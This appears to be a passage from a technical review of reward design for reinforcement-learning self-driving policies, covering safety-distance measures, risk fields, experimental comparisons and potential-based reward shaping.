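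Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule never hits the vehicle ahead, as long as their assumptions hold. The car may drive freely while the gap is safe. Once the gap becomes too short, the car has its reaction time to respond, then must brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can happen only after the gap has become too short, and the required response then stops the car in time.

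RSS also covers vehicles driving towards each other, both of which have to stop. If both travel at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², they need about 131 m between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, states separate safety theorems for vehicles travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

The required distance depends heavily on the parameters. If the car can guarantee braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance drops from 40.4 m to 12.8 m. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² but the truck could stop instantly, the distance rises to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the truck can brake very hard makes driving extremely defensive, and that assuming too gentle a limit invalidates the proof, since the truck may exceed it. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between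 dry and icy roads.

RSS was originally a pass-or-fail rule. Under its assumptions, gaps of 41 m and 80 m are equally safe, so a reward that keeps rising with the RSS margin encourages the car to keep more distance than RSS requires. A margin of −10 m is worse than one of −5 m, but the RSS formula also doesn't determine how much larger the penalty should be.

### Rules over time

Some rules concern a stretch of time and not a single moment, such as Regulation 157's rule on restoring the gap after another car cuts in. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always" and "eventually within 5 seconds". Each rule also has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the rule holds and negative if the vehicle breaks it. Its size gives the room to spare or the extent of the violation. Writing *q* for robustness, the basic definitions are

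$$\begin{aligned} q(d \ge 10) &= d - 10 \\ q(A \text{ and } B) &= \min(q(A),\ q(B)) \\ q(A \text{ or } B) &= \max(q(A),\ q(B)) \\ q(\text{always } A) &= \min_t q(A, t) \\ q(\text{eventually } A) &= \max_t q(A, t) \end{aligned}$$

Robustness extends the margin to combinations of rules. Suppose another car cuts in and the gap over the next 5 seconds goes from 6 m to 8 m to 13 m. "Always at least 10 m" has a robustness of −4 because the smallest gap is 4 m too short, and "eventually at least 10 m" has a robustness of +3 because the largest gap exceeds 10 m by 3 m.

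The minimum makes sense for "and", because a combination of rules holds only if every rule does. A sum would let a large margin on one rule make up for a violation of another. As a training signal, though, the minimum reflects only the rule with the smallest margin. Suppose the speed limit is 25 m/s, so the car at 20 m/s has a speed margin of 5, and the gap margin is 8. The robustness of the two rules together is then 5. If the car drops back until the gap margin is 20, the robustness is still 5, and the algorithm gets no extra reward for the improvement. "Always" has the same problem over time, since the worst moment alone determines the score for the whole drive.

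The example also compares a gap margin of 8 m with a speed margin of 5 m/s, so the result depends on the choice of units. In km/h the speed margin is 18, so the gap rule now has the smallest margin and the robustness changes from 5 to 8, although the driving is the same. To avoid this, designers divide each margin by a reference value in the same unit. With reference values of 20 m for the gap and 5 m/s for the speed, the margins become 0.4 and 1.0. But the reference values act as weights, because they determine which rule has the smallest margin.

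In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch adapted robustness to a logic that describes computer control of physical motion. A rule that demands exact equality has a robustness of zero whenever it holds, so the minimum across all rules can't rise above zero, however far the vehicle is from violating the others. Their definition leaves such a rule out of the minimum once the vehicle satisfies it. They also let designers rescale margins, provided that the sign stays the same, so that speeding can be penalized more heavily than a departure from the model's assumptions about the brakes. One of their scaling functions peaks at a chosen distance from the limit, which would encourage a car to drive, say, 10 km/h below the speed limit.

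### Risk fields and probabilities

The measures so far mostly treat distance along the lane, but a car 2 m ahead and a car 2 m to the side pose different risks. A *risk field* gives every position around the vehicle a value. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, the penalty for another vehicle is

$$P_{\text{risk}} = \frac{1}{\left(1 + (g_x/r_x)^{\alpha} + (g_y/r_y)^{\beta}\right)^{4}}$$

Here *g<sub>x</sub>* and *g<sub>y</sub>* are the gaps between the two bodies, along and across the direction of travel. The paper gets them by taking the distances between the vehicles' centres and subtracting half the combined lengths and widths. The radii *r<sub>x</sub>* and *r<sub>y</sub>* are the desired clearances, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how fast the penalty falls in each direction. (The printed formula doesn't turn negative gaps into zero, but it needs this step. Otherwise a vehicle directly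 ahead would count as if it were far off to the side.)

The paper computes a geometric and a dynamic version of the field. The geometric version has fixed radii of 2 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways. The dynamic version has a lengthwise radius that grows with speed, taken from the RSS formula. For vehicles travelling in the same direction, the paper sets the lengthwise exponent *α* to 4. With that exponent and the RSS distance of 40.4 m from the truck example, the dynamic penalty is 0.06 at a gap of 40.4 m, 0.34 at 30 m, 0.79 at 20 m and 0.985 at 10 m. It rises by only 0.015 over the last 10 m before contact, so backing off slightly barely reduces this penalty when a car is already dangerously close. The geometric penalty only becomes significant in the last few metres.

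If several vehicles are nearby, only the riskiest counts, so moving away from the second-riskiest does not increase the reward. Taking the minimum over rules has the same drawback.

The field is a fixed function of positions and speeds whose shape its designers chose, so a penalty of 0.34 does not mean a 34% chance of a collision. A probabilistic measure would instead predict many possible futures and calculate the share that end in a collision, perhaps weighting each by its severity. This would suit training well, because an accurate probability would give the algorithm information at every step that it could get from a binary penalty only over thousands of drives. But it requires a model of how other road users behave, and if that model underestimates how often trucks brake hard, the penalty will be too small.

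The table compares the measures in four situations, using the same 12 m truck and the same RSS parameters.

| Situation | Margin to fixed 10 m limit | TTC | Headway | RSS margin | Dynamic risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 20 m/s, gap 30 m | +20 m | infinite | 2.1 s | −10.4 m | 0.34 |
| Both at 20 m/s, gap 5 m | −5 m | infinite | 0.85 s | −35.4 m | 1.00 |
| Car at 20 m/s, truck at 10 m/s, gap 30 m | +20 m | 3 s | 2.1 s | −29.1 m | 0.77 |
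| Queue, both at 2 m/s, gap 3 m | −7 m | infinite | 7.5 s | +0.9 m | 0.00 |

The collision term of Lu and colleagues is zero in all four situations. The fixed limit treats the harmless queue as a worse violation than tailgating at 20 m/s. TTC distinguishes only the closing car from the rest, and headway is 2.1 seconds for both the closing car and the car in the first situation. RSS and the field based on it rank all four situations sensibly, but they need more information, including braking limits that the car cannot observe.

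### From measurement to reward

The simplest way to use a measure is to add it to the other reward terms. *Balancing Progress and Safety* scales every term to a range of 0 to 1, which makes the trade-offs easy to read. Progress and risk both have weight 1, driving style has 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. The risk term is half the geometric penalty plus half the dynamic one, so the highest possible risk just cancels the highest possible progress. In the truck example, with progress at its maximum of 1, progress minus risk is 0.83 per step at a 30 m gap and 0.51 at a 10 m gap. In a sum, enough progress can always offset some risk, and the weights determine how much.

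Multiplying the terms instead of adding them removes some of these trades. Suppose the safety score is 1 minus the dynamic penalty, which makes it 1 on an empty road and 0.015 at 10 m behind the truck. If the designer adds this score to progress, a car parked on an empty road earns 0 + 1 = 1, almost as much as a car tailgating at full speed, which earns 1 + 0.015 = 1.015. If the designer multiplies the two, the parked car earns 0 and the tailgating car earns 0.015, so a policy has to both make progress and keep its distance to earn much.

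A factor of zero causes problems because it erases every other term. Shu and colleagues multiply their whole reward by 0 when the car is off the drivable road and by 1 otherwise. Off the road, the reward therefore no longer depends on the car's speed or the traffic around it. The other terms can also add up to a negative number, in which case leaving the road raises the reward to zero.

Caps limit how much a measure can contribute. An upper cap, such as the zero that Lu and colleagues' terms reach at 1 m, stops the car from earning more by moving further away. A lower cap, such as their −2 for leaving the road, keeps one term from outweighing the others. However, the algorithm learns nothing from the term beyond either cap. Qian and Mitsch apply an upper cap at the limit itself. The car receives only the reward for its goal while it satisfies the safety model, and the negative robustness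 is added only when it violates the model. They worry that a bonus for robustness would make the car overly cautious. The early warning then has to come from the model, which evaluates where an acceleration could lead before the car carries it out.

Thresholds turn a graded measure back into pass or fail. Abouelazm and colleagues describe time-to-collision (TTC) penalties that are constant below a critical time and zero above it. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the penalty is the same at 1.9 seconds as at 0.1 seconds. Such a penalty still comes earlier than one for a collision, but it starts just as abruptly.

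Braoui and colleagues first penalised the car for failing to brake within fixed distances of red lights and pedestrian crossings. The car stopped too early when the distances were large, and when they were small it learned to avoid the penalty and break the rule. They then placed an imaginary vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red or a pedestrian appeared. The car could then treat stopping at the line as following another vehicle, which their graded TTC and headway terms already covered.

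### A mixed reward from October 2026

Recent designs combine several of these forms. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, train a policy offline, which means that it learns from recorded drives without practising in a simulator. They score planned paths of 3.2 seconds, divided into 32 steps. The reward for step *h* is

$$r_h = p_h \prod_k f_h^k - c_h^{\text{area}} - c_h^{\text{ttc}}$$

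Progress *p<sub>h</sub>* is never negative and is capped at the speed limit, so speeding doesn't increase it. It is multiplied by six factors, which cover staying in the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, TTC and comfort. Each factor lies between 0.1 and 1, except comfort, which never falls below 0.5. Poor driving therefore reduces the reward for progress but can't bring it to zero. The two subtracted terms apply only near a serious violation. If the path contains a collision or goes more than 0.5 m outside the drivable area, a fixed return of −5 replaces the rewards of all 32 steps, and no rewards after those steps are counted.

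Time to collision (TTC) thus enters the reward twice, as a factor and as a subtracted penalty, while the −5 for a collision requires actual contact. Suppose the car closes on the truck at 5 m/s. The factor stays at 1 until the gap shrinks to 15 m, where TTC is 3 seconds. It then falls, and if the fall is linear, it is 0.64 at 10 m. At 4.75 m, TTC reaches 0.95 seconds and the subtracted penalty begins. At 2.5 m the factor reaches its floor of 0.1, and at contact the whole path gets −5. The algorithm therefore has a signal at every stage of the approach. When the car follows the truck at a constant gap, however, TTC is infinite and the factor stays at 1 even 5 m behind the truck, so the algorithm has no signal. No other factor depends on the gap, so the policy has to learn a safe following distance from the recorded human driving that it also imitates.

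The reward also fails the test of ranking the parked car above the crashed one. If full progress counts as 1 per step, a car that drives well for 30 seconds and then crashes earns about 300 before the −5 collision penalty, or about 95 with the paper's discount factor of 0.99. The parked car earns 0. The TTC factor and the TTC penalty signal a likely collision early, but they do not correct a collision penalty that is small compared with the reward for progress.

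## Do distance terms make learned driving safer?

A fair test of a distance term would compare the collisions, progress and speed of two policies that have the same algorithm, simulator and amount of training, with the term added to only one policy's reward. Few studies do this. Most papers that propose a graded reward also change several other things, and some score the result with a formula that closely resembles the reward.

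### Adding a risk penalty at junctions

*Balancing Progress and Safety* comes closest to a fair test. The team trained policies in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights, among randomly placed vehicles and obstacles. Each policy used camera images and laser scans to choose a target speed and a sideways offset from the lane centre, which a conventional planner turned into a path. The car's top speed was 6 m/s, about 22 km/h. The team used DQN, a learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action on a fixed list. They trained on seven junctions and tested on three others.

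The study compared three reward functions. The first rewards progress and penalises breaches of traffic rules, the second adds terms for lane position, desired speed and comfort, and the third also adds the risk penalty. All three have the same penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The networks, settings and number of training steps were also the same, so the second and third differ only in the risk penalty. The table compares those two at three traffic levels, given as a share of the maximum.

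| Traffic | Risk penalty | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
| 50% | yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| 75% | no | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
| 75% | yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
| 100% | no | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| 100% | yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

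The collision rate falls by 21 percentage points on average, a relative decrease of about 42%. The 21% decrease given in the paper's abstract seems to be in percentage points. Slower driving doesn't explain the drop, since the car with the risk penalty is 6% faster in light traffic and only 4% slower in the densest traffic. It also gets further along its route at every level of traffic.

However, the car now leaves the road far more often. Road exits rise by almost 10 points on average, which offsets nearly half of the fall in collisions. The paper calls this a necessary trade-off. The risk penalty is a more likely cause than the final penalties, because the car can reduce it by steering away from another vehicle and towards the road edge. At half the top speed, swapping a collision for a road exit would raise the final penalty from 37.5 to 50. Whether fewer collisions justify more road exits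 depends on what is beside the road, which at a real junction is often a pavement with people on it.

The team counted collisions and road exits directly, so the result doesn't depend on the risk formula being right. The paper also reports a higher cumulative reward, but this is weak evidence of safety, because training is meant to raise the reward.

The experiment would be stronger with one more control, a run with less reward for progress. A penalty near other vehicles lowers the net value of moving through traffic, so a smaller progress reward or a larger collision penalty might have prevented some of the same crashes. The paper also doesn't give the number of training runs behind each result. Even the best policy collides in 39% of drives in the densest traffic, so the experiment shows a graded penalty helping a poor driver. The benefit may be smaller for a good driver, which would have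 fewer collisions left to avoid.

### Risk scored by a vision-language model

A distance term treats a pedestrian waiting on the kerb the same as one about to step out at the same distance. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores risk with vision-language models, which relate images to text. One model compares an overhead view of the scene with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a crash. When a detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal, a larger model describes the danger in words, and this description also affects the score. The score sets a target speed, which falls to zero when the danger is severe, and the car earns reward for keeping to it. Like a distance term, the score gives a graded warning before a collision, but it doesn't measure how close the car is to one.

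Huang and colleagues trained the policy in one CARLA town with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. They retrained 11 other methods in the same town, with three runs per method, and tested each run on ten routes. The table shows five of the twelve methods.

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collisions per drive | Speed at impact | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary collision penalty only | 0% | 0.07 | 0.3 km/h | 0.5 km/h |
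| Weighted sum of speed, lane, steering and collision terms | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h | 24.3 km/h |
| Smooth driving | 40% | 0.60 | 6.1 km/h | 14.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL, the team's earlier risk score | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h | 14.4 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h | 14.5 km/h |

As in *DriveMind*, the binary baseline gets no reward for progress and hardly moves. DriveVLM-RL has fewer collisions than the weighted sum, but it drives 40% slower. The comparison with the smooth-driving reward is more informative because the speeds are almost equal, and DriveVLM-RL has a third as many collisions. However, these two methods use different learning algorithms as well as different rewards.

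The lead in success is small, at 17 of 30 drives (57%, from three runs on ten routes) against 15 for the weighted sum. In four towns where the policies had never trained, DriveVLM-RL reached its goal in only 5.8% of drives on average, compared with 14.3% for smooth driving. It collided more often than VLM-RL in three of those towns, but its collisions still had the lowest impact speed of the three methods in all four.

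Another test suggests the quality of warnings matters more than their frequency. When the larger model assessed every frame, instead of only those with a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, the success rate fell from 57% to 30% and collisions rose from 0.20 to 0.50 per drive. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to false alarms on empty roads and delays in computing the reward. They ran this version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

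### Training without a collision penalty

If a graded signal teaches a car to avoid danger, the car should learn to avoid crashes even without a penalty for them. Huang and colleagues tested this by retraining three of the methods with the penalty set to zero. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist then had no consequence. Hitting a car still ended the drive, which acts as a penalty because the policy loses the reward it could have earned afterwards. So only the collisions with people outside cars test the idea.

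By the end of training, 27% of DriveVLM-RL's recent drives included at least one such collision, compared with 33% for smooth driving and 34% for VLM-RL. The paper describes its collision rates in this setting as low, which is generous given the 27% figure. DriveVLM-RL also has no clear lead over smooth driving once distance is taken into account. It covered 865 m per drive and the smooth-driving policy 1,390 m, so drives with such a collision come to about 0.32 per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL and 0.24 for smooth driving. These rates are rough because a long drive with several collisions counts only once.

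The test routes raise another doubt, because removing the penalty made little difference to collisions there. DriveVLM-RL had 0.20 collisions per drive with or without the penalty, while removing it took the smooth-driving policy from 0.60 to 0.53 and VLM-RL from 0.10 to 0.13. Ending the drive after a crash with a car may have been enough to teach all three policies what they learned about collisions.

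### Imitation and other sources of improvement

Some of the best-known results with graded rewards come from policies that also imitate human drivers. The reward used by Lu and colleagues penalizes a car for being within 1 m of another vehicle or the road edge, but does not reward progress. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) point out that a car that never moves would be optimal under this reward if the surrounding traffic reacted to it. They say the policy learned to drive anyway because it also trained on an imitation loss, and because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and would run into a car that stood still. The improvement over imitation in Lu and colleagues' work therefore comes from a combination of methods that includes the distance penalty.

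Selim and colleagues studied such a combination by comparing three policies with the same network and recorded drives. The first only imitates, the second also optimises the mixed reward, and the third adds a constraint that keeps its plans compatible with how the surrounding traffic moved in the recordings. They tested all three on three sets of scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built from real driving data, with traffic that either reacts to the car or replays its recorded movements.

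Averaged over these six tests, the imitating policy scores 82.3 out of 100, the policy with the reward 82.6 and the policy with the constraint 84.4. Adding the entire reward, including both time-to-collision terms, gained 0.3 points, which is too small to count as an improvement because individual scores vary by about one or two points between checkpoints of the same training. Selim and colleagues didn't train a version without the time-to-collision terms, so the result doesn't rule out that those terms helped in some scenes while another part of the reward did harm.

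The nuPlan score also measures nearly the same things that the mixed reward encourages. Jaeger and colleagues describe it as an average of progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, with a score of zero for serious failures such as collisions. A higher score therefore shows that training worked, but a separate count of collisions would be a better measure of safety.

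### The evidence for simpler rewards

In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues challenged the long-held belief among researchers that simple rewards were enough only on empty roads and that traffic called for detailed guidance at every step. Their reward is based on the percentage of the route that the car completes. Lesser faults, such as speeding, multiply that reward by a factor between 0 and 1, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts 1.

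They compared it with the reward of Roach, a widely used driving policy. Roach's reward is higher the closer the car is to a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules compute. They trained policies on both rewards with PPO and gave them the true positions of everything around the car. They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of simulated steps averaged in each policy update. The table gives the CARLA driving score and its standard deviation over five training runs. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

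| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the detailed reward works better, as the older view would predict. With large batches, its performance collapses because the car stays parked on many routes and collects reward for its good position and direction. Some Roach policies also learned to wait at green lights. Standing still at a red light earns the full speed reward, and red phases in CARLA are long, so the car scored well by waiting for the next red.

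Jaeger and colleagues used large batches, which let many simulators run in parallel, to train a policy with the simple reward for 300 million steps. It scored 64, compared with 22 for the original Roach. Most of that gap comes from things other than the reward. Better training settings alone raised Roach to 34, and the best short run with the simple reward reached 38, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors. In a separate comparison with the simple reward, going from 10 million to 300 million steps, with larger batches, raised the score from 31 to 64.

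The final policy also did better than Roach on outcomes that the team counted separately. Its collision rate with vehicles was 0.36, against 2.42 for Roach, and its collision rate with pedestrians was 0.01, against 0.45. It drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with special knowledge of the test scenarios, so it didn't achieve these rates by driving slowly. PDM-Lite still had the highest score, 73.

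The collision penalty that Jaeger and colleagues used would have failed the parked-car check, because a drive that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns 0. They kept the penalty small so that an untrained policy wouldn't score lower for driving than for staying parked. The policy learns to avoid crashes mainly because a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, and with enough training that seems to have worked.

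This is stronger evidence against rewarding a car for matching a rule-based planner's choices than against distance terms. Roach's reward accounts for traffic only through the desired speed, if at all, and the policy got stuck because a parked car still receives reward. A penalty that applies only when the car is close to something gives no reward for parking on an empty road. But it still competes with progress, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that this kind of competition gets training stuck.

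Another system from 2025, GIGAFLOW by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, suggests that a reward with many terms can still work at very large scale, though it may need much more data. GIGAFLOW learns by self-play, with one policy controlling all the vehicles in the simulation. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it varies the weights of its reward terms at random during training and gives the policy the current weights, so that someone can choose good weights afterwards. It trained on 1 trillion samples and scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, while the largest version of CaRL scored 93.1 with 1 billion. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference in data, because GIGAFLOW counts every vehicle separately.

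The junction results and CaRL's results may both be right. DQN learns from one step to the next, so a distance penalty just before a collision helps it, whereas the version of PPO in CaRL adds up rewards over longer stretches. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that their simple reward may be harder for algorithms like DQN to learn from, but they didn't test this. A direct test would add a single distance penalty to the simple reward and repeat the training at 10 million and 300 million steps.

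### How far the results reach

None of these policies has a measured safety benefit on public roads. Huang and colleagues calculated their reward on a recording from a real vehicle, but their policy didn't drive the vehicle. Selim and colleagues put their policy in control of a full-size truck, which followed and overtook other vehicles on a snow-covered test track. They present these runs as qualitative evidence and give no collision or near-miss figures. Jaeger and colleagues leave transfer to real cars for later work and exclude problems specific to motorway driving, so their results don't show how a car should follow a truck at 72 km/h.

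So far, a graded penalty has helped most clearly in low-speed driving at simulated junctions, with a policy that still crashes often and already has rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. There, it prevented many collisions without slowing the car much, but the car left the road more often. With a suitable algorithm and hundreds of millions of training steps, a policy can learn to avoid most collisions from a much simpler reward, and nobody has yet shown how much a distance term would add in that case.

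## When does a distance term change which policy is best?

An added reward can help training find the policy that was already best, or it can change which policy is best. The risk penalty at the CARLA junctions may have done both, since the car collided less often but left the road more often. By a theorem from 1999, one form of added reward never changes which policy is best.

### The theorem and its proof

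Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what a designer can add to a reward without changing which policies are best. Their answer uses a *potential*, a function Φ that gives every state a number. In driving, the potential could be the margin or any function of it. At each step the car receives the change in potential, with the new value discounted:

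$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s′* is the next state, and this is *potential-based shaping*. The alternative is to give the car Φ(*s*) itself at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, treats this as direct shaping. The distance terms of Lu, Shu, Braoui and their colleagues are all direct.

According to the theorem, every policy that is best with potential-based shaping is also best without it, and vice versa. This holds for any original reward and any environment. The proof adds up the shaped rewards over a drive of *T* steps:

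$$\begin{aligned} G' &= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] \\ &= G + \left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots + \left[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\right] \\ &= G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) \end{aligned}$$

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last potential also drops out if the drive ends in a state with zero potential. If the drive never ends, the discounted potential approaches zero, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. That leaves *G′* = *G* − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

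Near-best policies also stay near-best, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the argument to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. A designer would need such a potential for a rule such as "restore the gap within 5 seconds of a cut-in".

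Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form makes a worse policy score best in some environments, though it may be harmless in others. The reason is easiest to see without a discount, where changes in potential add up to zero around any loop of states. If another kind of added reward yields a gain around a loop, a policy can collect that gain repeatedly.

In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along a line of states towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each step has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Each round trip then earns 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, the step back loses the 3 gained by the step forward, and the round trip earns −2, as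 it did originally. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point.

For a single known task, a designer may have more freedom to change the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a designer must know the task's dynamics to use that freedom, and developers of driving systems rarely do.

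### Potential-based shaping behind the truck

In the truck example, let Φ be 0.02 times the margin in metres, with no discount. The drive starts with a margin of 20 m, so the starting potential is 0.4. Each metre of margin gained adds 0.02 to the reward, and each metre lost subtracts 0.02.

Suppose the car slows to 18 m/s for the whole 60 seconds. It loses 6 in progress reward and gains only 2.4 from widening the gap by 120 m, so staying at 20 m/s is still better when the distance weight is 0.02. The car loses 1/20 = 0.05 in progress reward for each metre it falls back, so a weight above 0.05 per metre would make falling back the better policy. At 0.06, a car that stopped at once and let the truck drive 1,200 m ahead would earn 72, against 60 for keeping up.

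This dependence disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the drive. The slow car gains 2.4 on the way, then loses its whole potential of 2.8 in the last step, so its total from shaping is −0.4. The steady car gains nothing on the way and loses 0.4 at the end, so its total is also −0.4. The table compares four policies, with the truck at a constant 20 m/s.

| Policy | Progress alone | Return with final potential kept | Return with final potential set to zero |
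|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a 30 m gap | 60 | 60 | 59.6 |
| Slows to 18 m/s | 54 | 56.4 | 53.6 |
| Repeatedly closes to 10.1 m and drops back to 30 m | 60 | 60 | 59.6 |
| Closes to 10 m and stays there | 61 | 60.6 | 60.6 |

With potential-based shaping, a car that closes from 30 m to 12 m loses 0.36 in reward before it has broken the limit, but it gets the 0.36 back when it drops back to 30 m. The steady car and the car that keeps closing to 10.1 m therefore finish with the same return, just as they do with a binary penalty. The shaping can help the algorithm learn sooner which actions lead towards a violation, but it doesn't increase the total return for keeping more distance.

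Shaping cannot fix the problem in the last row. Closing the gap lets the car drive 20 m further, which adds 1 to its progress reward, and the truck in this simulation never brakes. Driving right at the limit therefore earns the most under the original reward, and the theorem guarantees that it will still be the best policy after shaping. To change that, the designer has to change the original reward or make the simulated truck brake sometimes.

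### Ends of drives

The leftover Φ(*s<sub>T</sub>*) can change which policy is best because, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes, a policy can influence its final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every final state. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to reach a final state eventually. The 60-second limit ensures this in the truck example, even if the car parks.

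In a crash, the remedy adds 0.2 to the car's reward. The potential falls from 0.4 to −0.2 as the gap shrinks from 30 m to nothing, and resetting it to zero at the crash raises it by 0.2. The shaping total is then −0.4, the same as for every other drive, so the 0.2 isn't a net bonus for crashing. The penalty for the crash has to come from the original reward.

A simulator may stop a drive after 60 seconds only to save computing time, even though the drive hasn't truly ended. Many algorithms then add an estimate of the reward still to come. That estimate already includes the shaping that would have followed, so the designer should keep the last potential in this case.

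If the only original reward comes at the goal, setting the final potentials to zero gives every failed attempt from the same start the same undiscounted return, no matter how close it got. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the final potentials to speed up learning, even though this gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

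### What a learner actually reaches

The theorem concerns the policies that are best in principle, but training stops after a limited number of drives. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied algorithms that store an estimated return for each action in each state. He proved that potential-based shaping gives these algorithms the same updates as training without shaping but with the potential added to the initial estimates. Shaping thus acts as a first guess, which enough experience will correct. A good guess saves time, but training may end before a poor one is corrected.

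Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return still achievable from each state, since it would leave the agent almost nothing to learn. By that standard, the margin in metres is a crude choice. It rises as much from 100 m to 120 m as from 10 m to 30 m, although the extra 20 m matters much more at the short gap. A potential that rises steeply at short gaps and then levels off would be a better guess.

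Neural networks add another complication, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. In the talk *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that values are stored separately. Bahrpeyma (2026) says in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that reward normalisation can also affect the guarantee. Multiplying the whole reward by a fixed positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But if a program clips the reward at each step, a large loss of potential may count for less than the small gains that preceded it, so the terms no longer cancel.

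### Ranked driving requirements as a potential

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, built a potential from a ranked list of requirements. Safety comes first, then the target, such as completing a lap, and then comfort. Each requirement gets a score from 0 to 1, and the potential is

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_i r_i(s) \prod_{j \text{ ranked above } i} r_j(s)$$

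The racetrack task has one safety requirement (not hitting the walls), one target and five comfort requirements. If the car is 60% of the way round and its comfort scores add up to 4, the potential is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4. If it hits a wall, the safety score drops to zero and so do all the other terms, so comfort can't make up for a crash. The safety score is pass or fail. In a second task, where the car follows another vehicle, distance is a graded comfort requirement.

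In simulation, the trained car followed the other vehicle without a collision in every test drive and reached the target in 99% of them. A car trained with a reward written by experts avoided collisions in 97% of drives and reached the target in 97%. Cars trained with two weighted sums of the requirements avoided collisions in 74% and 82% of drives. The team also ran the method on small model race cars.

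Berducci and colleagues state that their shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, which is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. Their statement covers drives without a discount, but they list the training software's default discount of 0.99. Their shaping term, Ψ(*s′*) − Ψ(*s*), has no γ in it. With a discount, the sum then no longer cancels and leaves

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Psi(s_t)$$

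in addition to the first and last potentials. In effect the car receives 1% of the potential at every step, which is a small amount of direct shaping.

The statement also sets no condition on how drives end. Suppose time runs out when a car has completed 90% of its lap in perfect comfort. Its final potential is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.4. A car that finishes the lap with comfort scores adding up to only 2 has a final potential of 4 and receives 1 for reaching the target, for a total of 5. Unless the program resets the final potential, the undiscounted shaped reward is higher for the unfinished lap.

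When Berducci and colleagues removed the comfort requirements from the car-following task, the car kept at least the comfortable minimum distance 85% of the time, compared with 55% with the requirements. With them, the car stayed within the maximum distance more often, 90% of the time compared with 61%, and its control was smoother. They say that comfort requirements had a positive effect in every task, but the average for minimum distance got worse in this one.

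If the theorem applied exactly, comfort could not affect which policies are best, because the original reward doesn't include it. The differences must come from incomplete training, the choice among equally good policies, or the gaps in the guarantee, and the experiment doesn't separate these. Designers who want comfort should put it in the original reward. The later version, *HPRS* (2025), extends the tests to eight simulated tasks and reports that comfort requirements don't affect training when they conflict with safety or the target.

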